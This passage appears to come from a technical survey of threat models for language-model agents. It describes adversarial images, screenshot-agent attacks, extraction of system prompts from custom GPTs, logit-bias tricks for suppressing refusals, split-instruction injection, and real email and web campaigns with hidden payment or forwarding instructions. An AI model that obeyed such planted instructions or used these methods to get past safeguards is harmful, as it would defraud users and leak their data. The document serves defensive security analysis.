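$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \log P(y_{\text{normal}} \mid t_{\text{first}}, \tilde{x}) + \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid c^{(k)}, t_{\text{trigger}}, \tilde{x})$$

Here x̃ is the altered image and c<sup>(k)</sup> is the conversation before turn k. The first term rewards a normal answer to the opening question, such as where the photo was taken. The second rewards the attacker's answer to the trigger question. Every five steps, the optimisation changes the conversation's length, up to eight turns, so that the image doesn't depend on the trigger coming at a particular turn.

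Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using image perturbations of at most 8/255. They tried to make the models recommend a stock, a political party, a phone and a car that doesn't exist. An attempt counted as successful only if the model gave the recommendation after the trigger and mentioned nothing related to it earlier. They found successful images for every model and target, including in conversations of up to 27 turns that continued for more than 10,000 tokens after the image.

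Both parts of the design mattered. An older attack trained on a single question almost always failed after the first turn, and adding the normal opening answer helped only in short conversations. The full attack still worked when the questions were reworded, though slightly less often, and it worked about as well on two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacks on models available only through an API as an open challenge.

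An average success rate understates this threat, because the attacker can test images before posting them. If only six of 20 images work reliably in test conversations, the attacker posts those six, and each can reach many users.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots receives a picture of everything on the page, including material that the site's owner didn't make. A seller can upload a product photo, a tutor can upload a portrait, and an advertiser can buy a banner. None of them needs to control the site, so an adversary can still use this channel when the agent is restricted to trusted websites.

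The attacker still can't choose where the picture appears or what surrounds it. Han and colleagues studied agents that receive a screenshot with a list of labelled items and reply with the label to click. The same photo might be item A on one page and item C on the next, so an image trained to produce "A" would often make the agent click a competitor's item. The researchers therefore trained each image on many rearranged pages, updating the correct label each time. They also optimised the images only for the few words in the reply that the agent's software turns into a click, ignoring the explanation around them.

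Seip and Hein avoided the problem by not aiming for any particular output. Their attack increases the share of the model's attention to the screenshot that falls on the attacker's photo:

$$\log \frac{\text{attention to the attacker's photo}}{\text{attention to the whole screenshot}}$$

They averaged this over all five positions and changed the competing products during training. In both studies the attacker had the model's weights, so the high success rates apply to open models and models closely related to them.

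Success also depends on whether the agent acts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that succeeded 67% of the time while changing under 5% of a page's pixels. When Han and colleagues adapted that attack to their own tasks and counted only clicks that the browser carried out, it succeeded 9% to 16% of the time. The tasks and models also differed, so the stricter count may not explain the whole drop.

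Some agents read the page as text instead, either from its code or from the accessibility tree, a list of buttons, links and labels that blind users' screen readers also use. An attacker then can't influence the agent directly by changing pixels, but can use text that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as the white-on-white words in Saxton's fake council page.

| What the attacker places on the page | Reaches an agent that sees only screenshots | Reaches an agent that reads only text |
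|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes | Yes |
| Text hidden by the page's styling | No | Often |
| Words inside a picture | Yes | Only if software transcribes or describes the picture |
| Computed pixel changes | Yes | Only if a model describes the picture |

An agent that uses both kinds of input is exposed to everything in the table. Adding text doesn't necessarily make the screenshot safer. In Han and colleagues' tests, the attack worked 96.2% of the time on an agent with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and 95.8% on one with a marked-up screenshot.

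Filters that look for malicious instructions have little to detect in this kind of attack, because the image contains no words and buying a product is an ordinary action. Han and colleagues' attack still succeeded between 86.5% and 91.9% of the time against three defences designed for web agents. Giving the items random labels cut the success rate from 93.8% to 11.7% in the shopping tests, but it also cut the share of normal tasks the agents completed from 100% to 15.9%.

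## Which deployed systems expose which channels

The same model can run behind a chat website, a programming interface and a company's email assistant, and different people can write to it in each. The table below shows who can write to each channel in nine kinds of product, as of early December 2026. "User" means the person or program that sends the request, and "operator" means the business that built the product. An "outsider" is anyone else who can put content where the product will read it. An "insider" has access to the serving software and can usually write to every channel, so the table lists insiders only where ordinary users and operators can't write. A question mark means the answer isn't established.

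| Product | System prompt | History | User's message | Tool outputs and documents | Images | Settings and seed | Latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Operator | User (own turns) | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | Operator | Insider |
| Developer API | User | User | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | User, in part | Insider |
| Custom assistant made by a third party | Operator | User (own turns) | User | User, operator, outsider | User, outsider | ? | Insider |
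| Email or office assistant | Operator | User (own turns) | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | ? | Insider |
| Coding agent | Operator | ? | User | User, outsider | ? | ? | Insider |
| Browser agent | Operator | ? | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | ? | Insider |
| Image-generation service | ? | ? | User | ? | User, outsider | ? | Insider |
| Shared model-hosting service | User | User | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | ? | Insider, perhaps other customers |
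| Open-weight model run by its user | User | User | User | User, outsider | User, outsider | User | User |

The entries for the developer API come mainly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. Most of the others are based on how that kind of product works and on attacks against it, so a particular product may differ from its entry.

Outsiders appear in only two columns, with a possible exception in shared hosting. They need content that the product fetches or a user passes on, such as an email, a web page or a photo. For a coding agent, the content can be a bug report, as Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* demonstrated.

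An outsider can also gain a user's access by stealing a password. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test in which attackers had taken over an employee's account. They asked the employee's Copilot assistant about the company's structure and current conversations, then had it draft an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. This attack needs no hidden instructions, because the assistant is doing what its apparent user asks. Making the assistant ignore all instructions in incoming email wouldn't stop the attack.

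The exception in shared hosting is the reuse of cached segments, which could let one customer's request affect another's answer. It isn't established whether any commercial host reuses segments out of context, but providers and customers both have a reason to want as much computation reused as possible. For example, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens to read cached text on Claude Fable 5.1, a fortieth of the normal input price.

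### Settings that API callers can change

The "User, in part" entry in the developer API row covers several settings that OpenAI and Anthropic handle differently. The table shows what a caller can set through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Setting | OpenAI, Chat Completions | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | Depends on the model | No |
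| Seed | Yes, but being withdrawn, according to a user | ? |
| Token biases | Yes, on models that support them | ? |
| Format of tool inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Forcing the model to call a tool | Yes | No |
| Embeddings in place of text | ? | ? |

OpenAI's column doesn't show the differences between its models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for this interface, warns that support for a setting can depend on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A threat model for an application built on OpenAI's API therefore has to name the model as well as the interface. It isn't established whether Google's and Mistral's current APIs accept the same settings, or whether hosted image generators let customers supply a seed or the starting noise itself.

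OpenAI allows token biases from −100 to 100. At temperature 1, a bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e<sup>b</sup>, so the maximum multiplies them by about 10<sup>43</sup>. That makes almost any token certain, and the minimum rules almost any token out. But the same bias applies throughout the reply, so a caller who raises one token by 100 will probably get that token repeatedly. Biases are therefore better for suppressing the words of a refusal than for writing a compliant opening. A caller who wanted to write a whole sentence this way would have to request one token at a time and return each result as the start of the next reply, which requires prefill.

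Anthropic has closed several of these routes on its newest models. It tells callers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and both models reject prefill. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 also returns an error if the caller tries to force it to use a tool. The caller still has some control over the output, because it can require any tool inputs the model writes to follow a set format.

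Older models on the same platform can be more permissive. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026, requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 can still change temperature, top-p and top-k, but text generated with non-default values might not carry Anthropic's watermark. An ordinary customer can therefore weaken a provider's ability to recognise its own text by changing these settings, whereas the watermark attacks on open models tampered with the random number generator.

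The evidence on seeds is weaker because it comes from customers rather than from OpenAI. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting in Chat Completions and doesn't offer one in Responses, the interface it recommends for new projects. In a reply, a user complains that the setting was of little use anyway because the models' token probabilities changed from run to run.

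Losing the seed setting makes little difference to someone attacking a closed model, because they have no copy of the model on which to search for a harmful seed. The setting would matter more on a shared hosting service that runs open-weight models, because customers can download the same weights and search on their own machines.

### What having the weights changes

Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the whole program around it. In the notation for a model call, this user can write to every input, from the system prompt s to the seed r:

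$$W_{\text{user}} = \{s, h, u, t, d, v, z, \phi, r\}$$

The user can also retrain the model. An evaluation that holds any of the channels fixed understates what this user can do to misuse the model.

Now suppose an employee runs the office email assistant on a downloaded model, on a computer under their desk. An outsider who wants the assistant to leak a message can send emails and pictures, publish web pages and perhaps get a document into the supplier library. That gives

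$$W_{\text{outsider}} = \{t, d, v\}$$

or tool outputs, retrieved documents and images, which is the same set as before, when the assistant ran on a closed model in a provider's data centre. The outsider can download the model too, but editing the hidden states of their own copy does nothing to the employee's. Nor can they choose the employee's seed or rewrite the employee's system prompt.

The outsider can use what they learn to prepare an attack with their own machine. This may greatly raise the attack success rate, but the attack still has to arrive as an email, a document or an image. Calling both people "white-box attackers" hides the fact that only the employee can add a vector to the hidden states during the run.

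The outsider could gain more access by breaking into the employee's computer, which would make them an insider, or by publishing a poisoned model and hoping the employee downloads it. Neither attack follows from the weights being public. A customer of a shared host falls between the two people, with the same knowledge as someone who runs the model at home. The customer can write the whole prompt but normally can't access the latent state of the hosted copy.

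### Custom GPTs across several channels

OpenAI lets people make customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions, uploading files and choosing tools. In December 2025, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng) tested 96 of the most popular GPTs through several channels. Of these, 65 could browse the web, while only five had files uploaded by their builder, so products of the same type don't all expose the same channels.

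Wu and colleagues consider three attackers against a GPT. The first can only type into the chat. The second can also change a web page, file or outside service that the GPT reads, and the third can add files to the GPT's stored knowledge. None can edit the builder's instructions or the list of tools.

The researchers first tried to read the parts of each GPT that they couldn't edit. A plain request for the builder's instructions worked on 77 of the 96 GPTs. They then tried 12 variants on the remaining 19, and the best, which puts many examples of compliance before the request, worked on 16. Every GPT they asked for details of its tools or files disclosed them. Reading the instructions doesn't let a user change what other customers receive, but it does help an attacker practise on a copy. Wu and colleagues used leaked instructions to rebuild some of the GPTs for their tests of defences.

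They next tried to make the GPTs misuse three tools: an image generator to make a violent picture, a Python interpreter to list the system's root files, and a web browser to summarize an adult story. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table gives the number of GPTs on which each attack succeeded, calculated from the published percentages.

| Where the request appeared | Image generator (48 GPTs) | Python (40 GPTs) | Web browser (65 GPTs) | Total (153) |
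|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, in plain words | 16 | 15 | 31 | 62 (41%) |
| Chat, in plain words and then in encoded form | 33 | 33 | 65 | 131 (86%) |
| Another application open on the computer | 44 | 39 | 58 | 141 (92%) |
| An uploaded file | 46 | 39 | 61 | 146 (95%) |

Wu and colleagues report 75.8% for the encoded request, but they ran it only on GPTs that had resisted the plain one. The second row adds the successes of both attacks, which makes the comparison with the last two rows fairer. It is still uneven, because a GPT that resisted the plain request faced six tries in the chat and only three through a file. The combined count removes most of the large gap that the published averages suggest. A user who tries both requests in the chat succeeds nearly as often as one who uses a file, and more often when the target is the web browser.

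The last two rows also don't measure what an outsider could do. The tester put the request in a file or another application, then told the GPT to follow it. An outsider who plants a file can't type that follow-up message. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system's defences are weaker against instructions that don't come from the user. Because the user endorsed the instructions in these tests, the results are better evidence that moving a forbidden request out of the chat message helps a user get round a refusal.

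The word "knowledge" has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT stores a user's uploads in the same folder as the builder's files, and they treat both as part of the GPT's knowledge. The shared folder name doesn't mean that one user's upload reaches another user's conversation, and the study doesn't show this. A poisoned file from the builder, however, would affect everyone who uses the GPT, so the two kinds of file need separate entries in a threat model.

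The differences between tools are also hard to interpret, because the attack goal differed for each tool. The image generator resisted chat attacks best, but that may be because a request for a violent picture triggers more refusals than a request for a list of files.

### Attacks seen in real use

Attackers have been putting hidden instructions in emails since at least July 2025, when Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside ordinary-looking messages. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that almost all the prompt injections they were seeing targeted AI security tools rather than assistants, and tried to make the tools classify a malicious email as harmless. These tools scan all incoming mail, so an outsider can always send them input. A researcher told the trade publication IT Brew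 about a few dozen cases of hidden text aimed at filters in a single week, but had not seen the method work.

In *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, Sublime Security, where Scholten and Filar work, calls an attack "direct" if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to change a security tool's verdict. Both are indirect in the more common usage, which can confuse a reader who compares these reports.

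Attackers also use invisible text to evade email filters. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise them. Researchers had made the technique popular as a way of hiding prompts. Counting every email with invisible characters as a prompt injection would therefore overstate how often attackers target AI assistants.

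On 7 October, Barracuda reported a phishing attack aimed at both an employee and the employee's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email that looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the employee to open. Hidden text in the email could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. The assistant wouldn't need permission to send anything, because a misleading summary could be enough to get the employee to open the attachment. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the article gives no evidence that any assistant was fooled.

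*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security saw on 22 October. Financial controllers received emails with invoices of about $88,000, fake reply chains and an expiring discount. Hidden text instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an accounts-payable address. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not mention any loss.

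The forwarding address was at the target's own company, so a rule that stops an assistant from writing to strangers would have let this email through. The attacker seems to have wanted the invoice to reach the payments team from a trusted colleague. Requiring a person to confirm every new payment by another route would still help, because the fraud succeeds only when someone sends the money.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) documents two campaigns on the web. One site posed as documentation for a Python package. Hidden text and data meant for search engines instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to treat it as the official site. Both sites were full of search keywords to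 improve their ranking, so the attackers were trying to influence which pages agents retrieved as well as how the model responded. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported hidden instructions on live web pages.

Zscaler tested the payment site with an agent that could browse and pay, had no spending limit and used no real money. Four of 26 models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler also tested whether models would call the fake DeBank site trustworthy. None did when they also saw the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 called the fake one trustworthy when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it appeared alone. Zscaler supplied the hostile pages, so these tests don't measure how often an agent would find them.

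Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", but its report doesn't identify an agent that paid outside the laboratory. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had paid, because the site showed the same payment options to human developers. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists financial losses among the results. Its summary is AI-generated, and Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim of financial losses.

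Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection by May 2026. The true number could be higher, because a company that scans incoming email sees the attempt but may never learn what the recipient's assistant did with it. When an assistant forwards an email on an attacker's instructions, the mailbox's records can also look as if the employee chose to send it.

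## How to count the channels an attacker controls

The outsider who attacks the office email assistant can write to three channels: email text, web pages and attached images. The danger this person poses isn't proportional to the number of channels, so closing one of the three doesn't remove a third of it. A threat model can count at least four different things, and the results differ widely for the same outsider.

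| What to count | Result for this outsider |
|---|---|
| Entry points | Three |
| Parties who can write | One |
| Capacity, the amount of information the attacker can set | About 8,500 bits in a 500-token email, about 3 million in small changes to one image |
| The best attack found for each combination of channels | Seven success rates |

### Entry points and parties

Defenders can use a list of entry points to decide where to put filters and what to test. The number of entries means little, because it depends on how finely someone divides the system. Paul and Nandy divided their system into 14 routes. Counting subject lines, message bodies and signatures separately would turn the assistant's email channel into three without giving the outsider any new power.

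*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that get their tools from outside servers. It treats a tool's name, description, parameters and responses as separate attack routes, but whoever publishes a malicious tool controls all four. Someone who counts parties would count one attacker and test the four routes together.

Counting parties also helps identify combinations of channels that few real attackers could use. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) measured attacks on 13 models. The average attack success rate was 72.7% through the user's message, 27.6% through tool outputs, 7.9% through the agent's memory and 84.3% through all three together. An outsider can't normally write the user's message, and a user who can type the attack gains little from the other two channels. The 84.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an outsider would succeed.

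The number of parties doesn't reflect how many people belong to each. "Anyone who has the employee's address" is one party, whether fifty people have it or millions do. The count also gives the same weight to a stranger who can send an email as to an administrator who can rewrite the system prompt.

### Capacity

A channel's capacity is the number of bits an attacker can set through it, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a 500-token email holds about 8,500 bits.

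Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate by changing the embeddings of the first few tokens in a prompt. Fort chose random target tokens and adjusted the embeddings until the model's most likely continuation matched them exactly. The longest target that succeeded half the time, t<sub>max</sub>, grew in proportion to a, the number of tokens whose embeddings the attacker controlled:

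$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 N}$$

Here d is the number of values in an embedding, p the number of bits in each value, N the size of the vocabulary, and χ the number of input bits the attacker needs to control each output bit. In Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, one embedding has 2,048 values of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. By controlling one embedding, Fort could dictate about 128 output tokens, which hold about 2,000 bits, so χ is about 16.

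χ ranged from 15 to 25 across five Pythia models, which Fort calls remarkably constant. It was 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1, so the description fits the Pythia family better than models in general. Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing ordinary tokens, and needed about eight input tokens for each output token. This attack is far weaker than setting embeddings, mainly because a token holds so few bits, but it was about 2.6 times as efficient per bit.

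Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues later ran a similar test, though not a direct replication, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They trained one input vector per text and measured the longest text a model could reproduce with at least 99% of its tokens correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 1,568 tokens of book text or 792 tokens of random words. Capacity again grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen.

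On Pythia 1.4B, one vector could hold 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128. On Llama 3.2 1B, which has embeddings of the same size, a vector could hold 316. The number of bits an attacker controls therefore doesn't determine how much output they can dictate, even for models of about the same size.

The values an attacker may choose also matter. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) used optimised vectors to try to disable the steering built into a model. The attack worked when the vectors could take any value. It did little when they had to be mixtures of the vectors for real tokens, and nothing when each had to match a single real token.

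Capacity is also a poor measure of danger because most harmful actions need very little of it. Choosing one of 1,000 possible actions takes ten bits. If an attacker needed 25 bits of input for each of those ten bits, a 15-token sentence would be enough. Changing each pixel value in a 512 × 512 image by up to eight steps offers nearly 400 times as many bits as the 500-token email. But computed pixel changes rarely make a closed model do what the attacker wants, so the email is probably still more useful to an outsider. Capacity limits an attacker mainly when the channel is tiny, like a 32-bit seed, or when the goal is to dictate a long text exactly.

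### The best attack for each combination

The remaining method measures what an attacker can achieve with each set of channels. Let S be a set of channels, and let Π(S) contain every strategy open to an attacker who can write to those channels and no others. With the goal, knowledge and attempt budget held fixed, define

$$V(S) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(S)} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

where "sup" means the highest success rate that any strategy reaches or approaches. Adding a channel c can't lower V. An attacker who gains c can leave it alone and do whatever they would have done without it, so every strategy in Π(S) is still available:

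$$\Pi(S) \subseteq \Pi(S \cup \{c\}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(S) \le V(S \cup \{c\})$$

The proof requires that the attacker can choose not to use the channel. Someone who takes over a supplier's email account and locks the supplier out may have to keep writing, because silence would raise suspicion. The proof also requires that the system stay the same. If the company adds an image filter when it learns that outsiders can send pictures, V may fall, but the new V is for a different system.

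Nobody can try every strategy, so a test gives only a lower bound on V(S), if we ignore chance and the judge's mistakes. The email assistant's three outsider channels have 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 7 combinations to test: each channel alone, the three pairs, and all three together. Paul and Nandy's 14 routes would have 16,383 combinations.

The inequality saves some of this work. If email text alone succeeds 60% of the time, then V is at least 60% for every combination that includes email text. If a thorough search through all three channels almost never succeeds, the six smaller combinations are probably safe too. A company that finds a high rate for all three still needs to test the smaller combinations to decide which channel to close.

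### Why measured rates can fall

V can't fall when the attacker gains a channel, but published success rates sometimes fall. The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results for an instruction in a malicious tool's description, a false error message in its response, and both together. The last column shows the expected rate if the two attacks succeeded independently.

| Model | Description | Response | Both | Both, if independent |
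|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 27.2% | 66.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 19.0% | 76.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 66.6% | 22.1% | 66.9% |
| Average of ten models | 20.2% | 39.2% | 52.9% | 51.9% |

On Qwen3 8B, adding the description to the attack cut the success rate from 66.6% to 22.1%. An attacker who controls both routes could leave the description clean and succeed 66.6% of the time, so the 22.1% figure understates what that attacker can do.

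Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks through different routes reinforce each other, because the combined attack has a higher average than either attack alone. But two independent attacks would also have a higher combined average, almost exactly the measured 52.9%. The average hides strong reinforcement on Llama 3.3 and interference on Qwen3 8B. The comparison with independence is rough, because the description-only attacks ran alongside harmless tools and the others did not. This doesn't affect the drop from the response attack to the combined attack on Qwen3 8B, since both ran without harmless tools.

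One attack can also make a model more likely to resist a later one. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested pairs of attacks that reached an agent one after the other through its stored memory. When the first attack tried to make the agent use a tool without permission, it succeeded 70% of the time on a Claude Opus model and 50% on GPT-5.5. The models resisted the same attack more when it followed an attempt to steal credentials. Researchers with a fixed budget may also search less thoroughly when they have more channels to cover, and results from small samples vary by chance.

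*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of prompt injection tests, counts a test case as broken if any attack in a collection succeeds. With this scoring, the measured rate can't fall when a channel is added, as long as the collection for the larger set of channels includes every attack already run on its subsets. The drawback is that larger sets get more attempts, which raises the rate even if the extra channel is useless.

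### Two channels that work better together

Suppose the best attack through channel A succeeds 2% of the time, the best through B succeeds 3%, and the best through both succeeds 15%. If the attacker just launched the two separate attacks and they succeeded independently, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)(1 - 0.03) = 4.94\%$$

The other 10 percentage points come from combining the channels. For example, an email might contain a false invoice that a web page appears to confirm.

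The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each channel adds over every order in which the attacker could acquire them. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, because it then raises the rate from 3% to 15%. B adds 3 points or 13:

$$\phi_A = \frac{2 + 12}{2} = 7 \qquad\qquad \phi_B = \frac{3 + 13}{2} = 8$$

The two shares, which add up to 15, understate how much the defender gains by closing either channel. Closing A lowers the rate by 12 points, not 7, and closing B lowers it by 13, not 8.

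In a second system, A alone succeeds 7% of the time, B alone 8%, and both together 15%, so the Shapley values are again 7 and 8. Closing A leaves a success rate of 8% in this system but 3% in the first. A defender who sees only the Shapley values can't tell the two systems apart, so they need the three original rates to know how much closing a channel would help. They also need to know what closing each channel would cost and how likely attackers are to use it, and no split of the success rate includes that information.

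### Whether agents reassemble a split instruction

An attacker who can write to several channels could put part of an instruction in each, so that no single text contains the whole instruction. In *Divide and Inject* (September 2026), Lee, Wei and colleagues tested whether agents would combine the parts and act on them.

The attacker in this threat model controls some of the content that an agent's tools return, but not the user's task, the system prompt, the tools or the model. The attack splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments, places them in long stretches of filler text and adds a cue to combine them. Another model then revises the fragments and the cue based on the agent's responses. Each search can run the agent up to 129 times, with access to every tool call but not to the model's internals. A real outsider would need a copy of the agent to run this search.

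Lee and colleagues tested seven models in three environments: email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat program Slack. Each environment had three ordinary tasks and nine harmful objectives, three each for stealing data, damaging a reputation and deleting data. Pairing every task with every objective gives 27 combinations per environment, or 81 for each model and condition.

Their main comparison was an attack that kept the instruction whole and used the same kind of search. They also ran three other whole-instruction attacks, and the second column below shows the best result of the four for each model. The split attacks used about 8,000 tokens of filler.

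| Model | Whole instruction, same search | Best of four whole-instruction attacks | Split, within one text | Split, across tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 66.7% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 2.5% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 17.3% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 84.0% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 38.3% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
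| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 32.1% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 41.1% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

Splitting the instruction within one text nearly doubled the average attack success rate. The gain ranged from about one percentage point on GPT-4.1 to more than 60 on Qwen. The rate rose from 31.7% to 69.8% in email and from 15.9% to 55.0% in Slack, but only from 50.8% to 59.3% on GitHub.

The search was essential, since an earlier fragment attack without one averaged only 5.1%. Because the search stops as soon as an attack works, these rates are best read as the share of pairs an attacker can break within about 129 tries, not as the chance that one planted text will work.

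To separate the effect of splitting from the effect of filler, Lee and colleagues ran a further test on the four models with the largest gains. Whole instructions succeeded 29.3% of the time without filler and 25.3% with it. Fragments never succeeded without filler, but succeeded 75.3% of the time with it. It isn't clear why the filler matters so much. The 75.3% figure is higher than a typical rate because the test used only the models with the largest gains.

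Some of the successes may not have required the agent to combine the fragments. When the researchers removed both fragments from attacks that had worked, leaving only the cue, the attacks always failed. With one fragment and the cue, they succeeded 0% to 29.3% of the time, depending on the model, the environment and which fragment remained. In those successes, the single fragment contained enough for the agent to guess the rest.

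The last column of the table shows the test closest to an attacker who writes in several places. The researchers put the fragments in separate tool outputs, repeated each one three times and added an opening passage that encouraged the agent to connect related information. The attack succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, about the same as the best whole-instruction attacks. Doubling the filler raised the average to 47.6%. On Qwen, the split attack that had worked 71.6% of the time within one text almost stopped working.

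Agents can therefore act on an instruction that no single tool output contains, but splitting an instruction across outputs doesn't reliably make an attack stronger. An attacker might still split it to get past a filter that checks each output separately. Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to later work, so their results don't measure how much splitting helps against such a filter. Both fragments arrived as text from tools, which for the email assistant resembles two emails, or an email and a web page. They didn't test whether an agent would combine words in an email with words in an attached image.

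The attacks often disrupted the user's original task. Agents completed it in only 49.4% of cases under the split attack within one text, so a user might notice that something had gone wrong.

### Coverage of a list of attacks

Another approach is to list every known type of attack and count how many a set of tests covers. A May 2026 audit did this with 507 types of inference-time attack. It drew 401 from 932 security papers and added 106 by working out what else an attacker might do. It sorted them into a grid of six techniques and four targets: getting past a model's safety training, hijacking its tools, stealing information and disrupting the service.

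The three main benchmarks in the audit covered at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, covered four. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test prompt injection against agents, covered two. Three further benchmarks added no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tested service disruption or attacks on a model's internals.

The audit describes the three main benchmarks as covering separate cells, but its detailed mapping puts AgentDojo and InjecAgent in the same two cells. This overlap is consistent with the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which found that security and prompt injection benchmarks had the most uniform methods of any group.

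The 25% depends on giving every cell equal weight. Weighted by the number of attack types in each cell, coverage is about 80%, because most published attacks fall in the cells that the benchmarks test. If cells with only partial coverage don't count, it drops to 17%. The audit objects that the 80% figure reflects what researchers like to study rather than what is dangerous. That is a fair objection, but equal weights don't reflect danger either. A measure of risk would need at least three quantities for each type of attack i:

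$$\text{risk} = \sum_i P(\text{attempt}_i) \times P(\text{success}_i \mid \text{attempt}_i) \times \text{harm}_i$$

A covered cell means that a test exists, not that any system passes it. How much each cell matters also depends on the defender. A company worried about outsiders attacking its email assistant can mostly ignore attacks that edit the model's hidden states, since outsiders can't reach them, but it may care a good deal about service disruption. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and an email that did this could run up a large bill.

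Lists of attack types also tend to miss combinations. Only one of the audit's 316 types of jailbreak is for hybrid attacks, and only one of its 47 types of prompt injection is for composite attacks. In the two-channel example, a tester who tried A and B separately would have covered both items on the list and found rates of 2% and 3%, but missed the 15% rate for A and B together.

### Counting risky properties instead

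Some rules avoid success rates and count properties of the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of these. It builds on a similar rule for the Chromium browser and on the "lethal trifecta", a warning by the programmer Simon Willison. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

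- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

If the email assistant can send its replies, it has all three properties. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after an employee approves the draft. Searching the web can also leak private data, because a web address can carry that data out of the company. For a similar agent that books travel, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the agent constructs.

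Under this rule, one untrusted channel counts the same as three, so the developer doesn't have to estimate V for seven combinations or know whether an agent would reassemble a split instruction. If the assistant can't send a confidential message out, it doesn't matter how the outsider's instruction arrived.

This simplicity has drawbacks. An agent that can read one calendar has the second property just as much as one that can read the payroll. Limiting an agent to trusted recipients can also fail. It would not have stopped the invoice fraud of October 2026, which went through the target's own accounts department. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent misleading answers or misuse by the user.

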